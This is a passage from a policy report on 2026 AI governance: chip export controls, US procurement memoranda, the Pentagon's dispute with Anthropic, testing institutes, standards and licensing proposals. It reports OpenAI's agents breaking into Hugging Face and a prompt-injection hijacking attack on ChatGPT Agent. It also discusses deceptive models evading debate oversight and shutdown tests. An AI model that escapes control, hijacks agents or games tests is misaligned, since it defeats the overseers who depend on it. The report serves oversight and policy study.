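The largest recent case concerns Megaspeed, a data-center company with an office in Singapore. Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The company is also suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to its chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). Neither allegation has been proved. Shipping the chips to China without a license would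 have been illegal, but many companies believed that renting them out was allowed. According to the November rule, some earlier rentals also needed licenses, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also left unclear whether sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a license. After it stopped enforcing the January 2025 rule, some exporters may have concluded that a subsidiary in Singapore could buy the chips freely. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) stated that these sales still needed a license because the requirement predated that rule. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought Blackwell chips without licenses for as long as 18 months, though Trump administration officials dispute that the gap existed. If exporters did misunderstand the requirement for a year,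 it did little to restrict these sales during that time.

### The effect on Chinese developers

DeepSeek's history supports opposite conclusions about whether chip export controls work. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. A few months later, DeepSeek released V3, which competed with leading US models even though it was trained on only 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 with slower connections between chips to keep it just under the limits of the first US controls, issued in October 2022. BIS closed that gap in 2023 by dropping connection speed as a criterion.

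The shortage was therefore real, and it pushed engineers to use their chips more efficiently. V3 shows that a well-run company could come close to the frontier with computing power that the rules allowed at the time. It does not show that the controls failed, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. Since other developers can copy efficient methods, a chip limit restricts them less each year unless the government keeps lowering it.

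### Do export controls reduce catastrophic risk?

Supporters argue that each additional company at the frontier is another place where a model could escape or thieves could steal its weights. Chips are also unusually easy to control because they are physical objects, only a few companies can make them, and a laboratory can measure their performance, whereas nobody can measure whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. If controls keep foreign competitors a year behind, US developers could spend that year on safety without losing their lead.

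Companies cite competition as a reason to weaken their promises. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. Supporters of US chip controls can argue that a company with fewer serious rivals would find it easier to keep such a promise. Critics can answer that the controls had been in force for more than three years by then and had not created enough of a lead for Anthropic to keep its commitment.

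How much export controls reduce risk depends heavily on what the leader does. Suppose two developers, one American and one Chinese, each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is just under 2%. If export controls keep the Chinese developer from reaching a dangerous level for a year, that year's risk falls to 1%. If the American developer also uses the time to fix its containment, the risk might fall to 0.5%. But if the government and investors put extending the lead above all else, and haste doubles the American developer's risk, the total is back at 2%.

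Critics also point out that the controls do not restrict the companies closest to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using chips that the company could legally own. Nvidia has long argued that restrictions guarantee Chinese companies a market for their own chips, and that once those chips are good enough, Washington will lose its influence over how China uses them. Even the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chipmakers, accepts that export controls matter for national security, so the dispute is mostly about their breadth and design.

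For military uses of AI, the export controls mainly shift risk from one country to another. If the Chinese military gets weaker models and the US military keeps stronger ones, Americans are safer from a Chinese attack and Chinese people are more exposed to an American one. But an epidemic started with a model's help would cross borders wherever the model's developer was based, so having fewer capable developers would reduce that danger for everyone. People outside the United States would, however, depend more on the choices of a few US companies that their own governments can barely regulate.

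At most, the evidence suggests that chip controls can delay some dangerous models by an unknown amount. The delay is valuable only if someone uses the extra time, and the export rules do not require anyone to. The conditions on H200 sales make the policy look even less like a safety measure. They protect deliveries to US customers and, together with the 25% fee, let China buy more computing power on terms unrelated to how safely it trains its models.

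### Training without permission

China licenses AI services for the public and the United States licenses chip exports, but neither system requires a domestic developer to get permission before it trains a model. A company in Hangzhou could train the virus model and use it internally for a year under the research exemption. It would have to file only when it opened the model to the mainland public, and the content tests might not reveal the danger. A San Francisco company that trained the same model on American chips in an American data center would have disclosure duties under SB 53, but it would not need an export license for the chips, the training run or the release.

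Proposals to license frontier development would require approval at that earlier stage. The two existing systems contain some of the parts such a license would need. BIS has ways to count computing power, track large buyers and trace subsidiaries to the companies that own them. Chinese regulators have a process for examining hundreds of services a year before release, with a measurable pass mark. But neither government has a test that could identify, before or during training, a model that will be too dangerous to build.

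## US federal purchasing rules and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also influence AI developers as a customer, because a supplier that rejects its contract terms loses the sale. It can set those terms without a vote in the legislature and cancel the contract if the supplier breaks them. US civilian agencies follow three memoranda from the White House budget office, which deal almost entirely with everyday harms. The Pentagon sets its own terms, and in 2026 it excluded Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models.

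### What agencies must do before they use AI

Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued two memoranda in April 2025 to replace earlier ones from the Biden administration. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers agencies' own use of AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect critical infrastructure or people's rights, safety or access to services. Examples include AI used to screen applicants for federal jobs, diagnose patients and identify criminal suspects.

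An agency must test a high-impact system before using it and write an impact assessment, which a colleague who did not help develop the system must review. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and keep people in charge of it. It must also collect feedback and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. If a federal agency used the program that marks down applicants over fifty, it would have to consider unlawful discrimination in its assessment.

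Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, which New York City's hiring law never requires of employers. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, and small, short pilot programs are exempt.

M-25-21 mainly addresses deployment harm, though its list of high-impact uses also includes controlling critical infrastructure and working with hazardous biological agents. A government laboratory would have to test a model before using it to design experiments on dangerous viruses. The memorandum does not cover a member of the public who asks the same model for help with such experiments at home.

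### What suppliers must accept

Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, sets contract terms for AI that agencies buy. Suppliers need an agency's consent to train commercial models on its private data. They must protect personal information and make it practical for the agency to switch to a competitor. They must give the agency enough access and time to evaluate the system on test data that the supplier cannot see. These terms address privacy loss, poor performance and wasted public money.

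The third memorandum, M-26-04, is Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Issued in December 2025, it requires the output of language models to be truthful and politically neutral. Suppliers must provide their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks or test results, user instructions, and a way to report bad answers. An agency can ask for more, including tests for political bias, and can end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation.

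M-26-04 therefore addresses another deployment harm, false or slanted information. A model that accurately explained how to make a dangerous virus would satisfy both its principles. The supplier's documents might reveal that danger, but the memorandum does not require the agency to reject the model because of it. Hickok (2026) also criticizes M-26-04 for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only where practicable.

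Evidence about compliance comes mostly from the agencies. They must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and a summary of each waiver, but M-25-21 does not require them to publish impact assessments or test results. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, used the inventories to count 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. This count measures how fast agencies adopt AI, but not how well they test it.

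None of the three memoranda applies to national security systems, such as those that gather intelligence or command military forces, though M-26-04 encourages agencies to follow it for those systems.

### Two limits on military use

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

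Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The limits on Claude's use would therefore have protected people only if the Pentagon respected them or someone reported a violation.

The surveillance limit addresses a deployment harm, loss of privacy, though on a national scale. The weapons limit is harder to classify. One autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target might kill a few people, but thousands of weapons running the same model could all make the same mistake.

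In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it.

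Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, and the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The arguments on each side

The government's main concern is reliability in war. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation, or build in undetectable biases. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. A commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's permission. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier creates uncertainty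 for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses of essential technology.

Anthropic replied that it had based its limits on what it knew about its own models. Its tests had convinced it that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and it argued that existing laws did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government could simply stop buying Claude instead of applying a label usually reserved for companies from hostile countries.

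Both positions have an accountability problem. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI weapons, but they have no say over a company's terms of service. Yet a government's promise to follow the law protects people only as well as the law does, and the government itself writes many of the rules on weapons and surveillance.

### Conflicting rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. She found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands, and relied instead on a loss of trust in the company.

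The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the government's behavior did not fit well with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and Michael told the company the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Judge Lin concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

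The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The judges found, 2–1, "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon's stated reasons, as the court described them, came largely from an under secretary's memorandum. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the majority considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology.

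Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws, but they differ on how much evidence officials need. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and outside companies test each new version of Claude before use, and that the government had not explained why those tests were insufficient. The government can reasonably answer that no test can prove a model has no hidden behavior. But that is true of every developer's models, so the case against Anthropic depends on whether its disagreement with the Pentagon made sabotage more likely.

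Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but reject the wider bans on other agencies and on contractors' unrelated business. After the August ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

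### Could contracts require frontier safeguards?

An agency could require a developer to protect its model weights against skilled thieves and to let outside experts test for dangerous abilities before release. M-25-22 already gives agencies access for their own tests, and the government sets security standards for the cloud services it uses. Vought advises agencies not to demand sensitive data such as model weights, but a developer does not have to hand over its weights to prove that it guards them.

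Federal contracts are a weaker financial incentive than the size of federal budgets suggests. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.5% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. If the required security cost $200 million a year, such a company would be better off giving up the contract. The government would have much more influence if its contractors also had to buy only from developers that met the terms. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in canceled contracts.

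The government's need for the product can also limit the conditions it sets. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that other suppliers would accept his terms. An agency with several good suppliers can insist on safeguards and buy from whoever agrees. If the only company with the model it wants refuses, or if every supplier does, the agency must drop the condition or go without. Many agencies also buy through resellers, which may be unable to make the developer change anything.

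The largest gap in purchasing rules is developers' internal use of their models. An ordinary contract covers the product the agency receives, so it would not have applied to the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to sell that model. Similarly, guarding the Pentagon's copy of a model would not stop someone from stealing the weights from the developer's own computers.

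The government can also write contracts that cover a company's other work. Many federal contractors, for example, must check that all their new US employees are allowed to work in the country, including those who never work on a government project. A similar clause could require a developer to secure every frontier model it trains, report escapes during testing and let outside experts examine models that only its staff use. The clause would not bind developers that sell nothing to the government.

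Such terms would also last only as long as officials wanted them. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and Vought replaced the Biden administration's memoranda without a vote in Congress. A later administration could add restrictions using the same bargaining power the Pentagon used to remove a supplier's. It would need people who could tell whether a developer had kept its promises, because a purchasing officer cannot judge from a supplier's documents whether a model could escape.

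## Public testing institutes and technical standards

A government needs specialists who can run their own tests to judge whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a virus. The United Kingdom and the United States each fund a public institute that tests frontier models, often before release, and develops methods that others can use. Technical standards turn such methods into agreed procedures. Both the institutes and the standards depend largely on developers' cooperation.

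### Two institutes and their budgets

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the UK's AI Security Institute to a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. It is a directorate of the science department, and no statute sets out its powers. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has attracted skilled people although private companies pay more, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

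The institute may soon have more money. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that the latest Budget provides another £500 million, only part of which will go to the institute. The £500 million covers frontier AI testing, cyber defenses that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains. CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate comes from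 the commerce secretary, who can change it without a vote in Congress.

CAISI is much smaller than its British counterpart, with a staff of a few dozen at most. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress wrote that NIST received $1.85 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI. That $10 million is about half a percent of NIST's budget, and it is a maximum, because the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ is "up to $10,000,000". The University of Washington reports that Congress had not finished the 2027 spending bills when its post-election session began, and that temporary funding runs out on December 11, 2026.

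### The American testing agreements

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, and said that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

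Developers often give CAISI a version of their model with weaker safeguards or none, much as the EU's Code of Practice recommends. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the tests concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The virus model fits that description well, and loss of control fits it less clearly, although OpenAI's agents have since made that danger easier to demonstrate. The center also compares American and foreign models, looks for hidden backdoors in the foreign ones, and represents the United States against foreign regulation it considers burdensome. Some of its $10 million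 therefore pays for trade and industrial policy.

### Britain loses access and regains it

In September 2026, Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also says the company declined to submit the model.

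A likely explanation emerged two weeks later. The White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request that developers withhold unreleased models from the institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

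The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the newest models again, after work with developers and the US government. But an informal request from a foreign government had apparently been enough to interrupt the tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute depends on developers' goodwill because it cannot legally compel them to share anything. The European Commission, by contrast, can legally demand access but has few people to use that power.

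### The NSA decides which models to test

The most important American change of 2026 gave the leading role in cyber testing to agencies other than NIST. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST is only one of the bodies the three agencies must consult.

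Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with selected partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. That is about 21 working days at most. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests, so the US period is just long enough if there are no delays.

The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking, it would not be a covered frontier model, and the 30-day window would not apply to it. CAISI could still test the model under its own agreement with the developer.

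The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the review may be too short, and the order provides no new money. Storing sensitive details about models on federal computers also gives attackers another target.

Outsiders know little about how the White House's voluntary AI testing framework works. The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Some secrecy makes sense, because a published test would show attackers which skills officials fear most and let developers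 train their models to score just below the threshold, but neither risk justifies keeping the starting date secret.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers check the tests. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

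CAISI has also lost some of its independence. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The pause was either partial or temporary, since NIST now lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). A testing body that answers to politicians may find it hard to publish bad results about companies they want to help or good results about companies they are fighting.

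### Repairs after testing

The best-documented case of a test that led to repairs concerns ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 to use websites and software on a customer's behalf. CAISI's team looked for ways to take over the agent and found two security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first considered the flaws useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with hijacking, in which the agent follows instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads.

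The combined attack could let an outsider control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. It worked about half the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

The UK institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers information that ordinary users do not have, including the reasoning of the monitoring system that decides whether to block an answer. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and in response the company changed its software, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its monitors. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the cooperation as a success.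 Still, the repairs were specific and made an attack harder, and few disclosure laws have had such a demonstrable effect.

In another British evaluation, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which run only on computers the developer controls or has approved. GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison helps governments judge how long they have before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as current closed models.

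By that measure, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as closed models released between mid-November 2025 and mid-February 2026. Safeguards on a closed model can therefore keep a dangerous hacking skill from the public for perhaps half a year. After that, an open model may offer the same skill with safeguards that users can remove. Hospitals and power companies have roughly that long to fix the weaknesses the closed model can exploit. The result covers only cyber capabilities, and the gap could be different for biology.

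CAISI is also producing methods for other agencies. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of chemistry test questions it created through a partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem is meant to help agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry. A purchasing officer could put such a test in a contract without inventing one.

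### Grants for alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The UK institute started a fund for it, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million. Researchers can receive up to £1 million each, along with computing power. By February 2026, contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft and others had raised the total to £27 million, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects in eight countries.

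The institute's research agenda includes how people can supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Suppose a model writes 10,000 lines of code, too many for an engineer to check. In a method called debate, a second model earns a reward for finding a flaw and the first earns one for defending its work. They narrow the dispute to a single line, which the engineer can check. The method can fail if a dishonest model splits its argument into so many small steps that its opponent can detect that there is an error but cannot find it. Working out when honest arguments win is a mathematical problem, and a company rushing to release its next product has little reason to spend years on it.

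The institute thinks the need is urgent. In a letter published on November 30, 2026, it wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. It added that recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Its officials believe AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they say they are highly uncertain.

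These grants target loss of control more directly than most of the laws in force, which require developers to describe or manage the danger with existing methods. If someone finds a better method, the grants cannot make developers adopt it, but a regulator could do so by treating it as part of the state of the art that the EU's Code of Practice requires.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

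Lawmakers can reward companies for following a standard. Texas's AI law, in force since January 1, 2026, gives a company a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework. Colorado's repealed AI Act offered a similar defense. California's SB 53 only requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account, so a developer could comply by explaining why it makes very little use of them.

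EU law gives standards more weight. Once the Commission accepts a standard for the AI Act and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, officials must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can use another method, but then it has to show that the method meets those requirements. Most companies will choose the standard, so the committee that writes it largely decides what the law means in practice.

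Contracts can make a standard binding without legislation. A bank might buy a chatbot only from a supplier certified as meeting the standard, and an insurer might charge an uncertified developer more. If the supplier promises to follow the standard and does not, the bank can sue for breach of contract.

Judges can also use a standard to decide whether a company was careless, even if the company never agreed to it. A company that follows common practice can still be found careless. In 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although most other tug operators did not supply them. A frontier developer could likewise be held liable for omitting an obvious, cheap precaution, even if every company in the industry followed a standard that left it out.

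### What four sets of standards cover

The best-known AI standards were written for very different purposes, and most have little to do with catastrophe:

| Standard or guidance | Status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Published January 2023 | How an organization finds and handles AI risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published December 2023 | How an organization manages its AI work |
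| European standards for the AI Act | In preparation | AI systems for high-risk uses |
| NIST guidance on misuse of dual-use models | Second draft, January 2025 | Severe misuse of a powerful model |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An employer with a hiring program would name someone responsible for it, list the people it could harm, compare selection rates and decide what to do about any bias. A frontier developer could follow the same steps for the risk that its model helps someone make a dangerous virus. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks, including bias, false information and help with making weapons. Neither document sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

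ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how companies manage AI, published by the two main international standards bodies. An independent auditor can certify that a company has an AI policy, clear responsibilities, impact assessments and a process for improving them. The company chooses its own objectives. A maker of photo filters can hold the same certificate as a frontier model developer such as Anthropic, which obtained one in January 2025. The certificate is useful evidence that a company is organized enough to notice problems, but it provides little information about whether a particular model is safe.

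NIST's misuse guidance is the only one of the four written mainly for mass-casualty and similar dangers. It advises a developer to estimate a planned model's abilities before training it, partly by looking at similar existing models. The developer should then decide how much risk it will accept, protect the weights in proportion to the danger, test the model and release it only when the safeguards are adequate. The guidance covers deliberate misuse by people, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. A developer could therefore follow all of this advice and still be unprepared for an escape.

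New standards may address that gap. The Prime Minister's Office promised that the UK institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. He hopes for a formal agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A standard could describe how to test whether a shutdown command works, but scientists would first have to agree on a test that a deceptive model could not pass by behaving well only during testing.

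### Why the European standards are late

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to begin work in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. It wanted the results by the end of April 2025. The drafters therefore started while the law's wording was still changing, and had less than a year after its adoption to finish.

Standards committees also work slowly by design. Experts, many of them unpaid volunteers or employees of interested companies, agree on a draft. National standards bodies then comment on it, and the committee must address their comments. The lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory found in 2025 that more than half of the AI committee's members came from companies or consultancies. These members know the technology, but some of them would also have to pay to meet any strict requirement they approved.

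Agreement was harder because of the subject. A toy standard can set a maximum amount of lead in the paint, which a laboratory can measure, but no comparable unit exists for a hiring program's effect on equal treatment or a border system's effect on the right to asylum. ISO/IEC 42001 could not be used instead, because it helps a company manage risks to its own goals, while the Act protects the people AI systems judge. The first important draft, on quality management, reached public comment only in October 2025. That month, CEN and CENELEC decided to let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and to skip a final vote in some cases.

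Late standards were a main reason the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties. Small companies had a fair argument for the delay, since without a standard they would have had to interpret broad legal phrases themselves and risk a fine if they guessed wrong. However, tying a law's start to a committee's progress gives members who want a later start an incentive to delay the standards. The Commission can get around this because the Act lets it write its own technical specifications if the standards are late or inadequate.

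The European delay mostly affects rules on everyday harms. The missing standards are for uses such as hiring, education and migration, and the Act's rules for frontier models apply without them.

### Testing without the power to stop a release

Governments, especially Britain's, fund testing and alignment research aimed at catastrophic risk, but most formal standards do not address it. The institutes' work reduces the risk only when someone acts on it, and neither institute gained the power in 2026 to make developers do so.

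The British government is considering new duties to report serious AI incidents and near misses, which could form part of the rules under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Cabinet Office says the wider changes could also help essential services prepare for autonomous systems that escape human oversight. Near-miss reports would give the institute evidence that California does not get under SB 53. The proposals do not include a right to test models, and officials have yet to work out the details with Parliament and experts.

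In the United States, Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, separately from the voluntary framework. Officials can therefore sometimes find the authority to act in an emergency, but developers cannot know in advance which test result would lead officials to use it.

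If the UK institute found, three days before a model's planned release, that the model could guide a novice through making a virus, its testers could show the developer their findings and warn ministers, but they could not stop the release. The European Commission could use the same evidence to keep the model off the EU market, provided that the institute was free to share it and the Commission acted quickly enough. In October, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but in Britain this was still only advice.

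## Proposals for mandatory audits, approval and shutdown powers

American and British officials have almost no legal power to stop a frontier model that their own testers find too dangerous. Legislators in California and Congress have proposed several such powers, as well as placing inspectors inside laboratories and limiting how much computing power a company may use for AI research. As of December 8, 2026, none of these proposals had become law. California had enacted two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

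| Measure | Main content | Status on December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Shutdown capability, safety duties, annual audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 813 (California) | State-approved verification bodies, voluntary for developers | Law |
| AB 1405 (California) | Registry and standards for AI auditors | Law |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (California) | Recommendations for mandatory standards, testing and shutdown | Published November 18, 2026; not binding |
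| AB 1 (California) | State-assigned evaluators, emergency orders | Proposal, introduced December 7, 2026 |
| SB 27 (California) | Limits on computing power for AI research | Proposal, introduced December 7, 2026 |
| Sanders–Casar bill (Congress) | Ban on superintelligence, federal approval of advanced systems | Proposal, not passed |
| Schatz–Warner bill (Congress) | Federal safety board | Proposal, not passed |

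### The argument over licensing

Markus Anderljung and 23 colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the best-known early case for regulating frontier AI development in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that a model can spread quickly once someone copies or steals it. They proposed safety standards and a duty to register and report. They suggested that a government could enforce the standards by requiring a license to release a frontier model and possibly to train one.

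A training license could work in stages. A company might get permission to train up to a certain amount of compute, and then have to stop and test the model before continuing. If examiners found that the virus model had begun to give useful laboratory advice, they could refuse permission for the rest of the training. They would need their own count of the compute used, because governments now rely on developers' figures. They would also need a test that detects a dangerous ability while it is still developing, and no one has such a test.

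Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who favors open models, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that such licensing could concentrate power dangerously, because the few approved companies would have full use of models that everyone else could use only on those companies' terms. He would regulate uses of AI instead of its development, but that would come too late for the virus model. His worry about power is harder to answer, because although a license could restrict what the holder does with the model internally, a government that grants licenses can also favor companies it likes.

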